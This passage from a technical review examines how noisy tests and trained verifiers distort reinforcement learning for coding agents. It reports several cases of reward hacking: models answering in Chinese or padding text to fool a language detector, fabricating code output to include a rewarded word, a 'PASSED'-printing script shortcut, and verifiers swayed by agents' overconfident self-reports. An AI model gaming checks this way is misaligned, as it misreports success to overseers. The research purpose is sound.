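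Tolerance of label errors also differs between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on mathematics problems in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with the verdicts inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the verdicts inverted, although *J* is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Why a loose test is different

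In these experiments, a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time. Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial noise therefore doesn't represent a check that consistently misses the same errors.

Repository tests have such blind spots. CodeStory's sympy patch, which suppresses an error instead of correcting the check behind it, passes the hidden tests whenever an agent submits it. The false-positive rate for that patch is 100%, whatever the average over all wrong patches. The patch earns the same reward as the correct fix, so *J* between the two is zero and the reward doesn't favor the fix. If the tests also reject some correct fixes, for example because they require a function name that the issue doesn't mention, *J* between such a fix and the wrong patch is −1. A collection can contain both kinds of task and still have an average *J* well above zero.

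In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied repeatable errors by adding them to an otherwise exact check. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, on which two small models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct when trained without the added errors.

| Error added to the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives random wrong verdicts | Delay: it rises later but ends at a similar level |
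| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | Delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Plateau: it stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse: it falls almost to zero |

Repeatable false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the check rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. A model can do this only if the check accepts the right answer in some other form. If the check rejects every answer on a topic, the model learns nothing about that topic.

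The plateau for nearly correct answers occurs because GRPO learns by comparing attempts within a group. By about step 50, the check accepted almost every wrong answer the model produced, so almost every attempt passed. Few groups then contained both passes and failures, and learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model included them in different ways. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary calculation, but to include "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact check.

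### When a model exploits an error

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. The results depended largely on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were more or less likely to be correct than the average answer.

Accuracy collapsed when a common phrase appeared with wrong answers and plateaued when it appeared with right ones. A rare phrase that appeared with right answers could also spread and cause a plateau, because the model picked it up while learning to answer correctly. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers faded before they could harm accuracy.

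The check's error rate before training poorly predicted the results of training. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues changed the check to accept nearly correct answers only when they erred in one direction, which halved the accepted range. The new check accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it steered the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

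Using an exact check on every tenth step largely removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

By this account, a shortcut that works on many tasks is more dangerous than a gap in a single task's tests. For example, the original SWE-Bench Pro allowed a model to replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", which it could learn once and use everywhere. A missing test for Django's `urlize()` rewards one particular incomplete patch that is of no use on other tasks. But Egashira and colleagues studied only arithmetic, so experiments on code are needed to show whether this holds there.

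### Training on MBPP's own errors

The experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses the gaps that already exist in MBPP's tests. Its main analyses were preregistered. The same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps in two sets of five runs, which differed only in the reward. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task from the EvalPlus project.

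On new tasks, the models trained with the larger test suite scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests. The upper 95% confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, well below the planned threshold of 1.5 points for judging the original tests worse. Two other model families also stayed within that threshold. Both sets of models were scored with the larger suite, so errors that the original tests miss can't have hidden a difference.

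The original tests rewarded wrong programs during training and raised the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain on new tasks. However, only about half of the apparent false positives were actually wrong.

The models don't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded false positives leveled off within the first few training steps. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and these looked like honest attempts. This fits what Egashira and colleagues found, because a mistake that passes on one exercise rarely passes on the next.

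The gaps were also easy to find before training. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted which tasks would reward false positives during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

The result may not hold for larger models, longer training or tasks that involve whole repositories. In one model family, performance on tasks with loose tests also improved less under the original tests, but this pattern wasn't clear in the other two families.

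### How the SWE-Gym audit confirmed errors

Zhang and colleagues studied the question in repository tasks, where issues are vaguer and patches can break code elsewhere. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and flag any that might reject a correct fix.

To check each flag, agents running the two models wrote alternative patches that follow the issue but differ from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on them. A flag counted as an error only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's patch and the two debated. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

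The remaining 1,091 tasks (55%) have tests that reject some correct fix. On 810 of them, alternatives from both models failed the same test. Running the tests proves that they depend on the detail, but a model still judges whether the alternative is reasonable. Two researchers therefore examined 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that the assertion required something that neither the issue nor the repository determines.

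The false positives, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches, likewise counted only if a script exposed the damage.

Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 of the flawed tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue text, and removed the rest. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the hidden test requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't give. The model they planned to train failed all eight attempts. After they added the message to the issue, it passed seven.

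### Which errors reach the model

Many developers assume that tasks the model never solves are too hard, and drop them. In a sample of 512 of the original tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved.

The never-solved tasks with faulty tests did little harm in training because all the attempts in a group nearly always failed. These tasks made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures and from which the model learns. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the mixed groups. Dropping never-solved tasks would therefore remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that faulty tasks produce.

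In one pandas task, the issue asks for a warning that a way of passing data to a function will be removed, and the hidden test requires the developers' exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO then reinforced the attempts that matched the official wording, which the model may have memorised from the published code.

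To measure how common such rejections were, Zhang and colleagues took 20 tasks that were sometimes solved and whose flagged assertions could be removed. They removed those assertions and reran the tests on attempts that had earned no reward, and 30% of these attempts passed.

### What training on audited tasks gained

Zhang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3.5-9B models on each of four sets of 512 tasks. The first set contained original tasks, and the second contained audited tasks of matching difficulty. The third replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solved. The fourth combined the audited tasks with tests that catch known false positives. They evaluated the models on tasks from other repositories.

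| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 (638 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks without never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored on average 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro V2 than models trained on the original tasks. On each benchmark alone, some models trained on the original tasks beat some trained on the audited ones. When results were averaged over both benchmarks, every model trained on the audited tasks gained more than every model trained on the original ones. Training on the original set without its never-solved tasks brought no average gain over training on the full set.

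These gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points mainly reflect fewer false negatives. The audited set kept nearly all its original tests, so it still rewarded false positives. Only 42 of its tasks had a repaired issue text, so most of the benefit came from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. Part of it may come from hard tasks that the model could now solve.

The difference grew late in training. On 100 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to monitor progress, models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%. The table uses the version of each model that scored best on these tasks, so it doesn't show the full decline.

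### Why the added tests showed no benefit

Adding tests to catch false positives changed the scores by −0.1 and +1.1 points, both within the variation between runs. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing training patches. About half of the sampled false positives were on tasks with no new tests.

The new tests lowered the training reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points because they were stricter, not because the model had learned less. The reward fell by about as much when Zhang and colleagues applied the same tests to patches from models trained without them. In the two pairs of runs compared, models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models trained without them, so the new tests had hardly changed the models' behaviour on these tasks.

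The held-out scores could have missed a benefit, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 held-out tasks, but 15 of the passing patches are wrong. If better training replaces 10 of those wrong patches with correct ones, the model solves 55 tasks correctly instead of 45, but its score is still 60%.

An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that the model writes as many wrong patches as before. To measure that, someone would have to check its passing patches on held-out tasks with stronger tests, such as those from *SWE-ABS*. The reward comparison on the training tasks is more direct evidence, and it suggests any improvement was small.

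### Two studies that found gains

*Arctic-SWE* reports a clear gain from training with stronger tests. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 tasks whose original tests accepted a plausible but wrong patch, once with those tests and once with tests that reject such patches. Each added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour, and the reference fix still had to pass.

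The model trained with stronger tests led on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. After 200 steps it passed 59.1% of tasks, while the other model passed at most 55.5% in its first 350 steps. Both models' scores are based on the benchmark's original tests, so replacing wrong patches that passed those tests with correct ones can't explain the gain.

*Arctic-SWE* also compares 7,500 tasks that passed an audit of the issue, tests and reference fix with 7,500 that failed. The tasks that passed gave better results at all five points of comparison. The contrast is more extreme than in Zhang and colleagues' study, because every task in the second set had failed the audit, whereas an ordinary collection also contains good tasks.

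In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team filtered its training tasks with an agent that judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removed unclear tasks, overly strict tests and loose tests together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing false positives. Like Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen Team found more poor-quality tasks among those the model never solved.

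The results for filtering therefore agree, and only those for stronger tests conflict. This may be partly because the changes differed in size. *Arctic-SWE* used only tasks known to have loose tests and strengthened the tests for all of them. Zhang and colleagues changed 28% of their tasks and left most false positives in place.

The new tests also targeted different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added tests that check whether a patch breaks existing behaviour, which may be in an obscure function that no other task uses. The tests in *Arctic-SWE* reject patches that appear to solve the issue but don't. Learning to solve issues more completely should also help a model pass more of the benchmark's tests, but learning to avoid side effects may not.

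Another difference is that *Arctic-SWE* permanently retired a task once all eight attempts in a group passed, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models went through their whole task set about two and a half times. With loose tests, a task can be retired while the model is still solving it wrongly. By step 250, 40.9% of tasks had been retired with the original tests and 29.0% with the stronger ones, so the stronger tests kept more unsolved tasks in training.

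Chance may also have contributed, because most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use a single run for each training set. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on the original tasks, changing only the random seed, and the models scored between 58.1% and 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. That 4.2-point spread is about as large as the lead in *Arctic-SWE*. The lead persisted over many steps, but this is weak evidence against chance because successive scores come from the same two runs.

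## What a verifier learns from imperfect pass and fail labels

Hidden tests exist only for problems that a developer has already solved, so there are none to grade an agent's patch for a new bug. Agent developers therefore train a second model, called a verifier, to predict whether an attempt succeeded. They use its scores to pick one of several attempts, or as a reward in further training. The verifier learns from attempts at old problems, and success checks supply the labels, so any errors in the checks end up in its training data.

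### Where the labels come from

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built a verifier whose design later projects copied. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for code, and gave it the full record of an attempt: the issue, the agent's reasoning and commands, the output of those commands, and the changes to the code. They trained the model to answer "yes" for a successful attempt and "no" for an unsuccessful one. Because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, the score can take any value between 0 and 1:

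score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

The training data contained 1,318 attempts that passed SWE-Gym's tests and the same number that failed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 443 of the passing attempts, and Pan and colleagues' agent made the other 875. In these data, "yes" means the hidden tests passed.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the same format with a smaller model and 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. They reused attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had collected to train an agent, and added attempts by that agent. Claude's attempts had counted as successes if they passed unit tests, some written by developers and others by a language model that could see the reference fix.

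Rajan's audit flagged some of Claude's passing attempts as wrong, including one that sets a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the programmer has switched that option off. If this attempt was among the verifier's training examples, the verifier learned to answer "yes" to it.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained on far more data, about 100,000 attempts from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. They describe the labels as the results of the fail-to-pass tests and don't mention pass-to-pass tests. If they left those out, a patch that fixes the issue but breaks another feature would get the label "yes" even when the project has a test that detects the damage.

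### What the score estimates

These verifiers read the record of an attempt but run nothing, so they often can't tell for certain whether a patch is correct. Some attempts that look alike to the verifier are correct and others are wrong. Write *p*(*x*) for the share of attempts like *x* that are correct, and *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) for the check's two error rates on such attempts. Training moves the score towards the share of these attempts that *passed*, which is

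*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)(1 − *b*(*x*)) + (1 − *p*(*x*))*a*(*x*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for every attempt, this is the earlier formula for an agent's score, rearranged:

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Cai, Wang and colleagues prove the same relation for rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). If *a* + *b* is less than 1, an attempt that is more likely to be correct gets a higher score, but the scores themselves are off because they can only range from *a* to 1 − *b*.

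Label errors could matter a lot for web tasks. Judged against expert labels, web rules on average pass 3.9% of incorrect attempts (*a*) and fail 44.1% of correct ones (*b*). If a verifier learned from such rules and these rates applied to every attempt, even an attempt that was certain to be correct would score only 0.56. A developer who accepted only scores above 0.5 would reject every attempt with less than an 89% chance of being correct.

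The ranking can fail when the error rates differ between kinds of attempt. Compare these two:

| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| False-positive rate (*a*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| False-negative rate (*b*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct and accepted | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Wrong and accepted | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Attempt A is more likely to be correct, but B scores higher because the check passes half of the incorrect attempts like B. With the other numbers unchanged, B scores higher than A whenever B's false-positive rate exceeds 26%.

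Such differences can arise within a single task. In the Django task about `escape()`, a patch that wrongly leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes the hidden tests, while one that rewrites `escape()` incorrectly will probably fail them. A verifier trained on these results would learn to prefer small changes that make the reported example work.

This argument is an inference from the formula, and it assumes the verifier fits its training data perfectly. One could test it directly by training two verifiers on the same attempts, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels, and comparing their choices on patches whose correctness people have established.

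A real verifier might do better than the formula predicts, because it has to learn patterns that apply across projects. Learning about a gap in one pandas test doesn't help it predict results in Django. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels are wrong, but believe that a large and varied dataset still lets the model learn what correct work looks like. Their view is reasonable for errors unrelated to anything in the record, since those errors average out.

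More data won't remove a labelling error that many projects share. For instance, developers often test only the example from the issue, and a larger dataset makes that pattern easier for a verifier to learn. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that about a quarter of the passing patches in SWE-Gym were false positives, all of which break existing behaviour. If a verifier is trained on many such patches labelled as passes, it gets little training signal to penalize side effects.

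Shum and colleagues also removed every task that no attempt had passed, because its tests might be too strict. As in reinforcement learning, this filter keeps tasks whose tests accept incorrect patches or reject only some correct ones.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Developers often run an agent several times on the same problem and submit the attempt with the highest verifier score. An attempt can score high because it is probably correct or because the check tends to miss its mistakes. With more attempts, it is more likely that at least one scores high for the second reason.

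Suppose that 90% of an agent's attempts are like A in the example and 10% are like B, and that the verifier gives them the scores in the table. It picks an attempt like B whenever there is one. The results are:

| Attempts to choose from | Chosen patch is correct | Chosen patch passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 57% | 62% |
| 16 | 52% | 68% |

The verifier makes the agent worse, but grading the chosen patches with tests that have the same gaps will show a nine-point improvement.

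Retrying has a limit even when the error rates are constant. Suppose a developer reruns an agent until a check accepts the result. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of being correct, the chance that the accepted attempt is correct is

*p*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so in the first example of 100 patches, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the weaker agent stays at 75% and the stronger one at 95% however often they try. On a problem that an agent solves correctly only 5% of the time, the accepted attempt is correct 19% of the time. Most retries go to problems like this because easy ones usually pass early.

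Published results for trained verifiers are pass rates on SWE-bench Verified. Pan and colleagues report a success rate of 20.6% for a single attempt and 32.0% when their verifier chose the best of 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts passed on 42.8% of the tasks, and they attribute the gap to the verifier's mistakes. The 42.8% may itself be inflated, since each additional attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass the tests.

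SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym draw on different projects, but both use tests from developers' pull requests, so their tests probably have similar gaps. Still, the gain is unlikely to consist entirely of wrong patches. Suppose a fifth of the passes from single attempts are wrong, leaving 16.5% of tasks with a correct patch. Selection would then have brought no real improvement only if almost half of the selected passes were wrong. The highest estimate of the share of wrong passes on SWE-bench Verified is about 22%, although no estimate covers patches that a verifier selected. Running the tests from *SWE-ABS* on both the selected patches and randomly chosen ones would show how much of the gain is real.

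### What the verifiers respond to

Jain and colleagues trained versions of their verifier on different parts of the record to examine how it reached its answers. They then used each version to choose among 26 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy | Success rate of the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch and the full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
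| The patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The verifier chose better patches when it could also read how the agent had worked, even though a patch's correctness depends only on the patch. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on signals other than the patch, especially the agent's statements about its own work. In one case, the verifier accepted an incorrect sympy patch, and the passages that most influenced its answer, as measured by the model's attention weights, were the agent's claims that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked.

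The table only partly supports this conclusion. Removing the agent's reasoning lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, while removing the whole record lowered it by 5.2 points. The rest of the record includes command output, such as results from tests the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence. High attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

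Still, a verifier could reproduce the errors in the labels by learning to rely on an agent's confidence. An agent usually declares success once the reported example works. Loose hidden tests often check the same example, so they would pass many of these patches whether or not the fix is complete. The verifier could then learn that a confident summary predicts a pass.

Jain and colleagues also built a verifier that runs code. They trained an agent to write a script of ten tests for each issue, and ranked patches by how many they passed. They gave a score of zero to any patch that did worse than the best one on the project's existing tests. This verifier can detect mistakes that are hard to spot by reading the code, but on most problems, fewer than 20% of its tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning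 that a wrong patch passed them and the correct ones failed.

Selecting patches with the test-writing verifier alone gave a success rate of 43.7%, about the same as with the verifier that reads the record. Combining the two raised it to 51.0%. Jain and colleagues shortlisted patches with the reading verifier, ranked the shortlist by the generated tests, and broke ties with the reading verifier's score. When they replaced the generated tests with the project's existing tests, the success rate was 47.4%. The two verifiers apparently make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. At least one of the 26 attempts passed on 64.4% of the tasks, which leaves much room for better selection.

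### Ranking, calibration and the amount of data

Shum and colleagues measured two properties of a verifier besides its success at picking patches. AUC, a measure of ranking, is the chance that a random passing attempt scores higher than a random failing one. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual pass rates, so it is large if only half of the attempts that score 0.9 pass. They varied the ratio of passing to failing attempts in the training data and tested the resulting verifiers on attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash:

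| Passing to failing examples | AUC | Calibration error | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The ratio strongly affected calibration but hardly affected the ranking or the choice of patches. This is expected in theory, because adding more failing examples at random lowers the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for every attempt, so the scores fall but their order stays the same. Label errors that occur at a constant rate should likewise distort calibration but leave the ranking intact.

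More training data improved both properties. A verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. When a verifier was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, having it choose from more attempts could lower the success rate. Shum and colleagues explain that a single wrong attempt with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

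Older verifiers can have the same problem with newer agents. In Shum and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of tasks with a single attempt. Using the SWE-Gym verifier to choose from 32 attempts lowered this to 65.4%, while using SWE-RM raised it to 74.6%. The length of the attempts may explain much of this difference. The SWE-Gym verifier can read about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), and in a related experiment by Shum and colleagues, only 12.5% of attempts fitted within that limit.

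A verifier that selects patches well can still give a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved patch selection by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points). An agent improved steadily when trained with one, but training with the other collapsed. The verifier that worked for training had a 0.095 higher AUC and about a third of the calibration error. Both verifiers were trained on 20,000 examples, but the examples differed in their ratio of passes, the agents that produced them and the collections they came from, so the cause of the collapse isn't clear.

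In their main training runs, Shum and colleagues gave each finished attempt a reward equal to its SWE-RM score, plus 1 if it passed the tests. Agents trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for agents trained with the test results alone.

Under this formula, a wrong patch that passes always gets a reward of at least 1, and a correct patch that fails gets at most 1, so the verifier can't overturn a wrong test result. But when a wrong patch and a correct one both pass, the verifier can still separate them by scoring the correct one higher. This works only if its labels haven't taught it to miss the same errors the tests miss.

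Shum and colleagues calculated AUC and calibration error from test results, so neither metric can show whether the verifier has learned to accept wrong patches that the tests miss. When a wrong patch passes the tests, the verifier's measured performance improves if it gives the patch a high score and worsens if it gives a low one. A verifier that correctly rejected such patches would therefore look less accurate than one that had learned to accept them.

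### Correcting the labels

The simplest remedy is to run stronger tests on the stored patches and relabel those that fail, which doesn't require rerunning the agents. How well this works depends on the quality of the new tests. The tests that Zhang and colleagues added to SWE-Gym missed most false positives, and most of the repair tests in Rajan's experiment failed on the reference fix. Using tests that reject correct patches, without checking them first, would turn many correct labels into wrong ones.

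Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an agent to write better tests. The agent wrote both a patch and a test, and part of its reward depended on how many known wrong patches the test detected. The researchers subtracted 0.5 from this part if the test accepted a wrong patch written by the agent, and 0.25 if it rejected a correct one. On a fixed collection of patches, the share of accepted patches that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%.

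Mohsin and colleagues treated a patch as known to be wrong only if the benchmark's own tests rejected it. They left out variants that passed because they couldn't be sure these were wrong. The agent therefore gets no practice at detecting mistakes that the tests miss. Mohsin and colleagues note that their results measure agreement with the tests rather than correctness.

False negatives allow a different correction. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a task by adding a missing requirement to the issue text, an agent had to attempt the task again because it had never seen the requirement. A verifier's developer could instead keep the old attempt and its "fail" label, and give the verifier the revised issue text. The label then becomes correct, because an attempt that used its own wording for a warning fails a task that specifies the wording.

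Finding the affected tasks may not require running code. Claude's ratings from reading each task matched the audit's final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. These figures probably overstate the accuracy of reading alone, because the same two model families also helped decide the final verdicts.

Another approach leaves the labels as they are and corrects for their average error. If *a* and *b* are known, Cai and colleagues replace each reward with

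corrected reward = (reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

On average, the corrected reward equals the true reward. A second version requires only *b*, which is estimated by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Both versions were designed for reinforcement learning on mathematics. They build on corrections for supervised training, which is how the verifiers described here are trained.

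The guarantee requires *a* and *b* to be the same for every answer. Cai and colleagues report that both versions still helped in experiments that broke this assumption, but they acknowledge that some bias remains when error rates vary. In the example of attempts A and B, with *a* and *b* both set to 0.1, the correction changes A's score from 0.58 to the correct value of 0.60, but it changes B's from 0.70 to 0.75, further from the true 0.5.

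No correction of this form can fix the ranking, because it rescales all the scores in the same way, so the patch with the highest score stays the same. Cai and colleagues encountered a similar problem in GRPO, where the comparison within each group cancels any uniform rescaling, so the correction has to come after the comparison.

Some methods for noisy labels discard examples that are hard for a model to fit, on the assumption that these are probably mislabelled. This filter is likely to miss repeatable errors. If tests pass every patch with a certain kind of mistake, the labels are consistent and the model fits them easily. The filter could instead remove correct patches of a rare kind, which may be harder to fit.

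Human labels don't depend on the tests, but they are expensive and people disagree about some patches. The expert labels for web agents cover 1,302 runs, whereas Shum and colleagues needed at least 5,000 examples to avoid a verifier that got worse with more attempts. A few hundred careful labels are more useful for testing a verifier than for training one. They could also be used to estimate *a* separately for different kinds of attempt, which a correction would need to change the ranking.

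### Testing verifiers on known false positives

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the 484 false positives they confirmed in SWE-Gym as a benchmark for verifiers. A verifier that has only learned to predict test results should give these false positives high scores.

The 484 patches aren't enough on their own, since a verifier that rejected everything would score perfectly on them. The audit also produced about 680 passing patches that both model families labelled correct. For tasks with patches of both kinds, one could measure how often the verifier scores the correct patch higher than the wrong one. The original tests can't separate the two, so guessing would give 50%. A result reliably above 50% would show that the verifier had learned something the tests don't check.

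The benchmark would be limited because its patches come from one small model and people checked only a few of them. The false positives include only damage to existing behaviour, so they can't show whether a verifier detects incomplete fixes. Pan and colleagues and Shum and colleagues also trained their verifiers on SWE-Gym tasks, so their training data may include other attempts at the same issues. For a fair test, developers would have to leave these tasks out of the training data.
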